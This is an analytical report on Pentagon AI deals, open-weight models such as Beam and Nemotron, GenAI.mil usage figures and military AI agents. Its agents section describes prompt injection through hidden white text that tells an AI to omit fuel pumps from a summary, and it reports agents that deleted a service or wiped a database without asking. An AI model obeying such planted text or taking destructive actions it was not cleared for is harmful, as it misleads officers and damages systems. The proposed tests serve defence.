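On the reported terms, Google's agreement is stricter than xAI's only in a sentence that probably does not bind the Pentagon. If the intelligence office used Grok on its ten million phone records, existing law would be the only known limit. Using Gemini would mean ignoring a statement that the system "should not" do such work without oversight. The project would probably go ahead with either system, and Google would have to help if a filter blocked Gemini from doing the work.

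The companies differ more in what they have told the public. Google says it has the same red lines as OpenAI, no autonomous weapons and no mass surveillance, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Its employees, customers and members of Congress can hold it to that, even if a court could not. xAI does not appear to have made a comparable promise about its military work, so it has less to explain if someone uses Grok for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

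The papers on Google and xAI that The Intercept had obtained by September contain no oversight section like OpenAI's, but they did not yet include either company's agreement for classified networks. In July, Warren asked Hegseth how xAI's February wording differed from that of the May agreements, and no answer appears to be public.

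## Reflection and NVIDIA: models the Pentagon can run itself

Reflection and NVIDIA, which Michael classed as the open-source suppliers in the May agreements, both publish open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters and run the model without the maker's involvement. Once a Pentagon office has a copy, the maker cannot withdraw it or see what the office does with it.

### What changes when the Pentagon holds the weights

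On a classified network this is a smaller change than it sounds. Anthropic never published Claude's weights, but it could not read the Pentagon's prompts or switch off a deployed copy either. The differences lie mostly in the licence, in who may retrain the model, and in where new versions come from:

| | Closed model on an isolated network | Open-weight model the Pentagon runs itself |
|---|---|---|
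| Can the maker see prompts? | Often not, unless its staff or filters help run the service | No, unless the Pentagon brings the maker in to help |
| Can the maker switch it off? | Often not | No |
| What limits its use? | A negotiated contract | A public licence, plus any separate agreement |
| Can the Pentagon retrain it? | Only if the supplier agrees | Yes |
| Where do new versions come from? | The maker, under the contract | The maker, if it publishes any, or the Pentagon's own engineers |

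The licence matters most when the Pentagon's relationship with a supplier breaks down. If the contract for a closed model ends, a working copy may remain on the military's servers, but the Pentagon would normally lose the right to run it. Reflection released its first model, Beam, under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026). That common licence has no end date and no list of forbidden uses. NVIDIA's standard licence for open models permits commercial use and modified versions, and the company claims no ownership of the models' output (NVIDIA, 2026).

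Some open-weight licences are stricter. Marshall reported that under Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open, a firm with revenue above $20 million must reach a further agreement with Meta before selling the model as a hosted service. This requirement could affect a large defence contractor.

With a licence like Beam's, a lawful-use clause adds almost nothing. The Pentagon could download the model and use it for targeting without telling Reflection. Open-weight models are also the easiest to reconcile with Trump's June memorandum, which requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or alter the AI they depend on.

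Retraining is the larger practical gain. Organisations can adapt an open-weight model to their own private data on computers they control, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). If a closed model refuses to summarise a captured bomb-making manual, an intelligence office has to ask the supplier to change it. The dispute over "minimal refusal rates" in OpenAI's contract shows that such requests can be awkward. The office's own engineers could train Beam on examples of the task until it stopped refusing.

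The same training might also remove refusals that the office wanted to keep, such as refusing to give instructions for making a nerve agent. According to Deutscher (2026), *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, Reflection published Beam with training recipes and tools for measuring how a change affects the model's safeguards. These would help a careful office, but the Apache 2.0 license does not require anyone to use them.

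### Whether open weights are safer

Reflection argues on its website that open models are safer because more researchers can look for their weaknesses (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* makes the same case. Both companies stand to gain from the argument, but it is reasonable. For example, if university researchers found that a model often mistranslated dates in Persian documents, they could publish the fault, and the Pentagon could correct its own copy.

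Inspecting a model's weights has limits, though, because nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code. Researchers still learn most by testing the model. The training data can reveal more. NVIDIA publishes the datasets and training recipes for its Nemotron models along with the weights, according to its *LLM Info* (2026). A reviewer could search that data for text a hostile government had planted, but outsiders cannot search Grok's training data this way.

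The main argument against using an open model is that an enemy can download it too. Iranian engineers could run Beam on their own machines, look for wording that makes it leave something out of a summary, and put that wording into documents they expect American analysts to collect. With a closed model, they would have to experiment through a commercial service, where the maker might notice. Retraining the Pentagon's copy would give some protection, but a trick that works on the original may well work on the retrained copy too.

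A model retrained on Top Secret files would need the same protection as the files. NVIDIA writes that the weights of customised models "encode their operational knowledge". That makes a customised model attractive to the agency that owns it, but a stolen copy might reveal some of what the agency knows.

The Pentagon may have to do more of the safety testing itself. The White House has exempted American open-weight models from security reviews before release, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. The exemption makes it easier for Reflection to publish its models, but the government may not have examined a model before everyone, including the country's enemies, has it.

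### Reflection before and after 1 May

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, two former Google DeepMind researchers, founded Reflection in New York in March 2024. By February 2026 it had raised more than $2 billion, and Antonoglou said it hoped to release "the most powerful open-weight model in the world" later that year (Heath, 2026, *Inside Reflection*). In April, Laskin said the company was worth $25 billion.

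NVIDIA has been one of Reflection AI's main backers. It led a funding round in September 2025 with $500 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *1789 Said to Join Nvidia in Backing DeepSeek Rival Reflection AI* (2025). Its total investment had reached $800 million by October 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Constantin's *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (2026). NVIDIA's percentage stake does not appear to be public.

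Reflection's aim of rivalling Chinese open models had an appeal in Washington. On 30 April, the day before the Pentagon's announcement, the three leading open-weight models were all Chinese, according to *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. They scored between 52 and 54 on the firm's index of general ability, while the best closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 60. A Chinese model on an isolated American network could not send data to Beijing, but the Pentagon would still have to worry that the model's developers had trained hidden behaviour into it.

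On 1 May, however, Reflection had not published any models. It announced Beam on 5 October and released the weights on 16 October, more than five months after the agreement. Neither the Pentagon nor Reflection appears to have announced any use of Beam on a classified network.

Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), which reduces the computation needed for each answer. All 501 billion normally have to be in memory, though, so Beam needs a powerful server and would not fit aboard a small drone. It also works only with text, according to Turing Post, so it could summarise intercepted messages but not search drone video for a vehicle.

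In Reflection's own tests, Beam scored below the best Chinese models. It scored 80.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 88.3, according to *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026). On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software faults, Beam scored 80.9 and narrowly beat Inkling, an open model from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab.

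Independent test results have been less favorable. On the latest version of the Artificial Analysis index, which uses a new scale, Beam scores about 17.7 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 46.5, according to FutureSearch. Beam also trails a newer American model, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, which scores about 30.6.

Beam's main strength is efficiency. Reflection penalised it during training for using unnecessary tokens, and says Beam matches the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning with approximately a quarter to a third of the computation. Marshall reported that Artificial Analysis said early signs suggested Beam would be among the most token-efficient open models for its level of intelligence. This could matter on a classified network, where an office cannot simply rent more computers from the commercial cloud when demand rises.

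Reflection has delivered a useful model, but it falls far short of the one Antonoglou described in February. FutureSearch cites a report in The Information that a larger model is due in early 2027.

### How the Pentagon chose Reflection

In her July letter, Warren asked why the department had chosen a company with no public model and what criteria it had used. She also asked whether any official had communicated about the award with Donald Trump Jr., the president's eldest son, or anyone representing him. The Pentagon does not appear to have answered publicly. Reflection described the deal as a first step but does not appear to have explained why it was selected.

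The Pentagon plausibly had ordinary reasons for its agreement with Reflection. Michael wanted an American source of open models, and the Trump administration hoped Reflection would become a rival to DeepSeek, according to the Financial Times. Few American start-ups had both that ambition and billions of dollars to pursue it. The Energy Department also formed a partnership with Reflection later in May.

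But the Pentagon could not have chosen Reflection for the record of a released product. It may have seen an unreleased model or a technical plan, though it has not said so. OpenAI, Google and Meta had already published open models. Choosing an unproven company carried little risk if the Pentagon was paying Reflection nothing at that stage, but Warren's question about criteria is much more serious if it had committed money.

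Trump Jr. is connected to Reflection through 1789 Capital, an investment firm where he is a partner. The firm put $100 million into Reflection in the 2025 round, according to one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources. 1789 declined to comment at the time. Partners in such firms usually share in the profits, so Trump Jr. probably gains if Reflection does well, but his personal share is not public. Reflection had reached its $25 billion valuation before the Pentagon named it, so the agreement alone cannot explain that rise.

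Warren did not allege that Trump Jr. had contacted the Pentagon about Reflection. For her question, she cited a Wall Street Journal article about the company's plans for a data centre in South Korea. No public evidence shows that he discussed the company with officials, or that they took 1789's investment into account.

The question is part of a wider dispute about the firm. Reuters (2025) traced its rapid growth to Trump's election in November 2024 and his son joining it the same month. Raskin (2026), a House Democrat, wrote to the firm's leaders that it had "suddenly had the Midas touch" after the election. In January the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) listed Pentagon contracts and a $620 million loan to companies with ties to Trump Jr. or 1789. The list is a good reason to ask how the department handles such conflicts of interest, but it does not show how the department chose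 any one supplier.

The closest thing to an answer is a pair of statements about Vulcan Elements, a magnet maker that 1789 also backed. A Pentagon spokesperson told ProPublica that "no company receives preferential treatment" and that investors and political connections play no role. Trump Jr.'s spokesperson said Trump Jr. does not talk to federal officials about companies he has invested in. Both statements are general enough to apply to Reflection, but neither was a reply to Warren. The Pentagon could answer much of the question by publishing its criteria and any record of contacts.

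### What NVIDIA supplies

NVIDIA's May agreement most likely covers its Nemotron models rather than its chips. Michael placed NVIDIA among the open-source companies, and *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) also lists it as a source of models, separately from the cloud companies. A lawful-use agreement would make little sense for chips alone, because the Pentagon already gets computing power from those cloud companies and a chip cannot refuse to help with a targeting task. However, the department's release did not name any NVIDIA product.

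The terms are unknown too. Since Nemotron's weights are public, the Pentagon did not need a special agreement just to obtain them. It may have wanted engineers to help install and retrain the models, or vendor-supported software for running them, which NVIDIA sells as AI Enterprise.

A June announcement gives the best picture of how this might work. Palantir would use Nemotron to build models for government agencies on "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to unsecured networks. Agencies could train the models on their own data, improve them with feedback from daily use, and own the resulting weights. NVIDIA's examples were civilian uses such as food safety and highway maintenance, and it did not connect the project with the May agreement. But Palantir also makes Maven, so it could offer Nemotron to military users through software they already have.

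Palantir has a commercial reason to promote this arrangement. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, complained on CNBC that closed frontier models cost too much and leave customers unsure how well their intellectual property is protected, Axios reported. With Nemotron, Palantir can sell a customised model without passing prompts to OpenAI or Google.

Nemotron is a family of models for reasoning, working with images and speech, and finding documents, so it covers more kinds of work than Beam. A military unit could use one model to transcribe radio traffic and another to find related reports. Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, is meant for AI agents that work on long tasks. The Pentagon has not disclosed which of these jobs, if any, it uses the models for on classified networks.

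NVIDIA also offers Nemotron for "edge" devices, such as computers aboard vehicles and aircraft, so there is no obvious equivalent here to OpenAI's promise to keep its models in data centres, which may or may not limit autonomous weapons. A small model that runs on a vehicle would be useful for translating speech where there is no network connection, but the military could also adapt one for a weapon without asking NVIDIA.

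In early October, Nemotron was the most popular American model on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, and sixth overall, according to Forlini. The ranking is based on use, which depends heavily on price, so it is weak evidence of how well Nemotron would perform in military work.

### How far the two agreements reduce dependence

The agreements with NVIDIA and Reflection protect the Pentagon well against a supplier leaving or imposing new limits. If both companies stopped working with the Pentagon, it could keep using the open weights it had already downloaded. None of the closed suppliers in the May agreements is known to offer the same protection for its main models.

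They are much less useful for making the Pentagon's suppliers independent of one another. NVIDIA invests in Reflection, competes with it in open models and makes the chips on which Reflection trained Beam. The first stage of training used 6,144 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors and the second used 10,500. In June Reflection agreed to rent more of them from SpaceX in a deal worth $6.3 billion. It also ran many of Beam's practice environments on Google's and Amazon's clouds. Reflection therefore relies on four of the other seven companies in the May agreements.

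NVIDIA may come to control Reflection more directly. In October the Financial Times reported that NVIDIA was in early talks to buy Reflection or invest more in it. One option was for NVIDIA to hire Reflection's staff and license its technology, which could avoid a long regulatory review. The Justice Department was already investigating whether NVIDIA had structured a deal with the chip start-up Groq to avoid such a review. The talks with Reflection do not appear to have produced a deal. In September NVIDIA also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where Reflection published Beam's weights, for $12.93 billion.

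A takeover would not affect copies of Beam that the Pentagon already has. But it would put the next Beam and the next Nemotron under the same management, which might decide it needed only one. The Pentagon would still have eight agreements, but one fewer independent source of models. Thinking Machines or Meta could replace that source, since both publish open models and were not part of the May agreements.

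The Pentagon would also still need chips to run open-weight models. It could move Beam from Microsoft's cloud to Amazon's, but the model would probably run on NVIDIA hardware in both. Engineers can adapt a model to other companies' processors, though this takes work and may make the model slower. If NVIDIA's chips became scarce, having both Nemotron and Beam would help very little.

Replacing Claude was the first real test of the Pentagon's wish for alternatives, but Reflection came too late for it. The replacement was nearly complete by 10 September, Vincent reported, and Reflection released Beam's weights five weeks later. Grok and ChatGPT, the models known to have taken over work in Maven, are closed.

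Nemotron and Beam may still be worth having as backups, even if they are weaker than the closed models, because a commander who has lost access to the best model would rather have a slightly worse summary than none. Even after downloading Nemotron, the military would still have to fit it into classified systems, so the two agreements will protect the military only if its staff install the models, connect them to software such as Maven and test them before they are needed.

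## GenAI.mil and AI agents

The Pentagon has more experience giving its staff commercial models on unclassified networks, which it does through GenAI.mil. In May it cited the platform as evidence that its approach was working. More than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil in five months, "deploying hundreds of thousands of agents" and "cutting many tasks from months to days", according to the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*. The department did not name any of those tasks.

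### From one model to three

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with Gemini for Government, a version of Google's model. It has Impact Level 5 authorisation, so users may give it controlled unclassified information but nothing classified. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) says that grounding answers in Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A web search can help with public facts, but it won't show that the model has misread an internal memo.

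On the day of the launch, Hegseth wrote in an email to the whole workforce, "I expect every member of the department to log in" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). Some staff first learned of the platform from a pop-up on their screens, and a senior Army official said colleagues wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* collects these reactions, including complaints that nobody had received any training. The department had promised free training, and by mid-May it had trained more than 30,000 people, about one in 40 of the users it claimed at the time.

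Users can chat with a model, upload files and ask questions about them, search the web and run longer research tasks, according to CDO Magazine (2026). Google's examples of actual use include first drafts of white papers, summaries of long documents and briefing materials for senior leaders.

The department added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had expected its model to arrive in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). The department's version, ChatGPT Mil, is for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Users can make "custom GPTs", copies of ChatGPT with saved instructions for a recurring job such as filling in travel forms. Grok for Government has slower modes for harder questions and "reusable playbooks" similar in purpose to custom GPTs. Employees can put the same question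 to all three models and compare the answers, although all three may repeat a mistake in the document they are given.

### What the user figures measure

The 1.3 million figure in the May announcement is the number of people who had ever used the platform, so someone who logged in once in December counts the same as a daily user.

By the end of June, GenAI.mil had a total of almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On 22 September James Mazol, a deputy to Michael, gave the same total and said about half a million were "power users", who seem to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The number of power users is a better measure of habits than the running total, but Mazol's wording was loose, and he did not explain how the department had counted them.

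That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total. A weekly figure can't exceed the number of people who have ever used the platform, so at least one of the two is wrong or measures something else. Mazol's total was probably out of date, since it had not changed since June even though the department had just added two popular models.

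Officials compare these figures with a starting point of 80,000 users. DefenseScoop (2026) reported Michael saying that the Pentagon had only 80,000 AI users in December, while Mazol used the same number for the start of Trump's second term, almost a year earlier. Neither claim fits well with the use of NIPRGPT, an older unclassified chatbot that about 700,000 people across the Pentagon had tried before the department retired it at the end of 2025. The 80,000 may have been regular users, and the 700,000 everyone who had ever used the chatbot. If so, officials should compare the 80,000 with the half a million power users, which would still be a large increase.

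The average user did not use GenAI.mil much in its first months. In May, CDO Magazine reported 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users, about 44 each, or roughly two a week. One official told Vincent in September that staff could not bring in a piece of work unless they had run it through AI at least once. That may be a sensible way to make people learn a new tool, but it means some of the use was not entirely voluntary.

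None of these numbers measures whether the work improved, and the evidence for that is mostly anecdotal. Michael said that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). His deputy Jacob Glassman recalled that a short-staffed team used GenAI.mil for such a report and called the result its best in five years. Glassman did not name the report, so outsiders cannot compare it with earlier ones. He also said there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), and compared the problem to measuring the gains from replacing typewriters with computers.

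That comparison is fair for the department as a whole but too pessimistic for single tasks. The Pentagon sends Congress well over a thousand reports a year. It could have some teams write their reports with AI and others without, record the hours spent, and have reviewers count the errors without knowing which reports used AI. Even a good result would be little evidence of military benefit, because writing reports faster does not make targeting decisions more accurate.

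### How an agent handles a staff task

An agent carries out a series of steps towards a goal, whereas a chatbot answers one question at a time. In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer to GenAI.mil. The tool lets people without programming skills make agents by describing what they want in ordinary English. An official told Breaking Defense that some of the most popular agents draft standard staff documents, such as after-action reports on the lessons of an exercise (*Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, 2026).

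Suppose a brigade has just finished an exercise, and a staff officer wants an agent to draft the report. Agents vary in design, but a fairly capable one would work roughly like this:

1. The officer describes the job: read the units' reports, find problems that several units had, and write them up in the Army's format. The software saves this as standing instructions.
2. The model breaks the job into steps, beginning with a search for the reports.
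3. It produces a request to a tool, in this case a document search. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the results to the model as text.
4. The model uses those results to select the next step, such as opening a file or adding up the number of broken trucks. It repeats this until it has what the instructions call for.
5. It writes a draft, which the officer checks, corrects and sends.

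At step 3, the agent can choose the wrong tool or use the right one badly. It might search last year's folder and write a fluent report on the wrong exercise. If it is also allowed to change files, it might overwrite the originals. Breaking Defense describes a civilian case in which an Amazon agent, Kiro, reportedly deleted a software service to rebuild it, without asking anyone, and caused a 13-hour outage. The simplest protection is to limit what an agent may change, for example by giving it read-only access so that it cannot delete files.

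A second danger is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for an AI system in a document. A contractor who supplied faulty fuel pumps could add a line to a maintenance file, in white text on a white page, telling any AI system to leave fuel pumps out of its summary. The officer would not see the line, but the model would receive it along with the officer's instructions and might follow it. Developers can train models to resist prompt injection, but the training does not always work. An agent that reads web pages or captured documents is more exposed than one that reads only files from trusted colleagues.

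Errors can also carry forward. If the model reads "12 trucks" as "120" in step 4, it may then calculate spare parts for 120 trucks and recommend a larger budget. In the draft the officer reads, the mistake appears as a reasonable-looking sentence about spare parts. Another agent may later use the finished report as a source.

The main safeguard is the officer's review, which works well for an award nomination because the officer knows the person and can spot nonsense. It is less effective for a long report, since checking every figure against its source takes up much of the time the agent saved. The five hours in Michael's example would have to include that checking.

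Some agents on GenAI.mil do work where a mistake could do more harm. Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that agents were giving "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict" and replacing "static manuals". A manual can be out of date, but lawyers have reviewed it and every reader gets the same text. An agent might give two soldiers different answers to the same question about when they may fire on a building.

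### "Hundreds of thousands of agents"

The Pentagon has given inconsistent counts of its AI agents. The official quoted by Breaking Defense said that, as of mid-April, staff had built over 103,000 in less than five weeks. The figure in the May announcement was "hundreds of thousands". Two weeks later, Stanley testified that "over 60,000" had been deployed, and at the end of June he said there were more than 100,000 custom agents, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). A June notice from the Department of War repeated the figure of "hundreds of thousands".

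The figure Stanley gave Congress may have covered only agents that their makers had put into use, while the April figure included every agent built. That would explain the difference between 60,000 and 103,000, but "hundreds of thousands" still looks like an exaggeration of a number slightly above 100,000.

Most of these agents saw little use. By mid-April they had run about 1.1 million sessions (one person using one agent once), an average of 11 per agent. Popular agents can account for thousands of sessions a week, so many others must have run only once or twice.

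In September a US official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent, "I can't build agents." Vincent's article also carries a Navy photograph from July of the GenAI.mil task force teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents. The official also complained that GenAI.mil offered no API access, so staff could not connect its models to their own software, and that it could not work inside an email inbox. These limits may explain why the official could not build agents while sailors were being taught to. The official paid for Claude at home and could use it to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

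The two sides are therefore probably using "agent" for different things. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) describes Agent Designer as a way to make "digital assistants" that draft meeting notes or turn a large goal into a checklist. Many of these may be little more than saved instructions with documents attached. The official wanted software that could read a request in the inbox, look up the answer in another system and prepare the reply. The official's office may also have lacked the tool, but the complaints about the API and the inbox fit the first explanation better.

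Pentagon staff had made a great many small writing aids, and the Pentagon's count of agents is not evidence that a hundred thousand programs were acting on their own across military networks.

### Which agents could do classified work

The May announcement did not name any AI agents for classified networks or specify tasks or approval rules for them. No other public statement from that month identifies an agent cleared for classified work. Permission to run a model on a classified network does not determine which tools an agent may use or which files it may open.

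Two of the companies had at least discussed such agents. Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) quotes Michael as saying in March that Google's agents would start on unclassified networks "and then we'll get to classified and top secret". He also said that talks with Google were under way. Bloomberg reported that Google's agreement for classified work, signed in April, includes API access. Classified networks may therefore eventually get more capable agents than GenAI.mil has. A person familiar with NVIDIA's May agreement told Chiacu that it covers the company's Nemotron models, which developers use to build agents. Neither company is known to have named an agent running on a classified network.

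GenAI.mil stayed unclassified. Around the time of the agreements, Andrew Mapes, CDAO's acting second-in-command, told Federal News Network that the department wanted to extend it to IL6 and IL7. Edwards wrote in July that the platform already hosted seven companies' tools at those levels, but that probably confuses GenAI.mil with the May agreements. In late September Mazol was still saying that the department was "going to" spread frontier models to the Secret and Top Secret networks. Maven, however, had already been running frontier models on classified networks for months. The assistants that analysts can build in Palantir's software may have been the closest thing to AI agents in use on classified networks in May.

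In June, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, one of the projects in Hegseth's January strategy. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. CDAO leads the project with the military commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The named contractors are Palantir and Lumbra, a smaller company that makes software for coordinating agents. Neither is among the eight companies in the May agreements. The department did not disclose whose models the agents use or the project's classification level, but software that scans defence intelligence almost certainly runs on classified networks.

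| Agents | Supplier | Task | Known status | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on GenAI.mil | Google | Drafts, checklists, summaries | In use on unclassified networks since March | The user is supposed to review the output |
| Google's agents on classified networks | Google | Undisclosed | Under discussion in March | Undisclosed |
| Agents built on Nemotron | NVIDIA | Undisclosed | Agreement in May, no known deployment | Undisclosed |
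| Agent Network | Palantir and Lumbra | Scanning intelligence, presenting options | Launched in June, apparently still in development | Commanders make every decision |

The department wrote that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That rules out an agent that fires a weapon, but the agents still determine what reaches the commander. If they scan 5,000 reports and present three options, a commander can reject all three but can't easily notice a fourth that the software left out. Options that arrive in seconds may also add to the pressure on commanders unless someone deliberately slows the decision down. Haste reportedly contributed to the strike on the school in Minab.

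It is also unclear how much of Agent Network existed in June. The department announced a launch but promised testing "throughout development and fielding", which suggests the work was unfinished.

### Testing and control

The Pentagon has said little about how it will test its agents. It promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network but gave no criteria. Robert Malpass, a CDAO deputy for intelligence, praised a team that was working on how to evaluate the "safety, the trust, the reliability" of work that involves AI. His phrasing suggests that the methods were still being developed in April, when staff had already built 100,000 agents.

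The official who spoke to Breaking Defense cited the platform's IL5 authorisation as proof of "rigorous security controls", but those controls do not measure how often an agent misreads a report. None of these officials gave an error rate or a standard that an agent must meet before people rely on it.

Light testing may be good enough for office work. An agent that formats meeting notes for four people doesn't need a month of evaluation. But anyone can make and share an agent, so it is hard to know which ones are harmless. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that a defence intelligence security official was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents, but said that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge and acknowledged that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. The Pentagon could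 at least sort agents by what they can do, and require a formal test for any that can change records, send messages or advise on the use of force.

Agent Network needs much more testing than that. Testers could plant a false or outdated record in a copy of the data and count how often it turns up in the options, or hide an instruction in an intercepted document and see whether the agents follow it. They could also compare how often commanders notice a bad option when they have ten seconds to choose and when they have ten minutes.

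Defense One also cites a more basic objection from Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. He argued in July 2025 that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so it must fail at tasks that need more. This is a weak reason to doubt agents in general, because an agent can break a task into many steps or pass a calculation to ordinary software. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, was more worried about confident agents that work without a log or a human responsible for them, and mentioned a company whose agent had wiped a live database.

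Mapes defended the pace by calling AI a "race" in which the military could not take five to ten years over each new tool. That is a good argument against a ten-year approval process, but not against a few weeks of testing for an agent that will help choose targets. The department is also trying out agents on part of the paperwork for approving new software, a process that Stanley said can take up to two years. This could save a lot of time, provided the people who sign the approvals still read the evidence.

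By September the department had begun to reconsider how it uses agents, partly because it was short of computing power. Stanley told a conference that AI "is getting put into everything" and said, "That scares me, mainly because of capacity." An agent may call a model dozens of times for one task, so it uses far more computing power than a chatbot answering a single question. Stanley wanted the size of the model to fit each job. In May he had told Congress about plans for large data centres on military land, but those will take time to build.

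### The Super Intelligence Office

In September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and job titles. The Pentagon then renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. The office runs GenAI.mil and oversees Maven. Its programmes and partnerships were to continue "uninterrupted", according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

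The new name does not change the law or mark a technical advance. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that exceed human intelligence in general, so readers could easily think the office builds them. Most of its known work is more ordinary, such as giving staff access to chatbots and connecting military databases.

By late November, the leadership page on the office's redesigned website listed only Stanley and Mapes. Earlier versions had named other officials and their roles. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was in charge of Maven. An anonymous source told Vincent that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer held that job and that several other senior posts were empty.

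Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI start-up, said that reorganising is normal but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". A former military official warned that without transparency people could misuse AI or apply it to the wrong tasks. The names may be missing only because jobs are unfilled and the website is unfinished, and listing officials would not by itself prevent a bad strike. But the office has also published little about how it tests agents, and members of Congress have struggled to get answers about military AI. If an agent gives a soldier bad legal advice, or Maven recommends another school as a target, investigators will need to know who approved the software and who was responsible for checking it.
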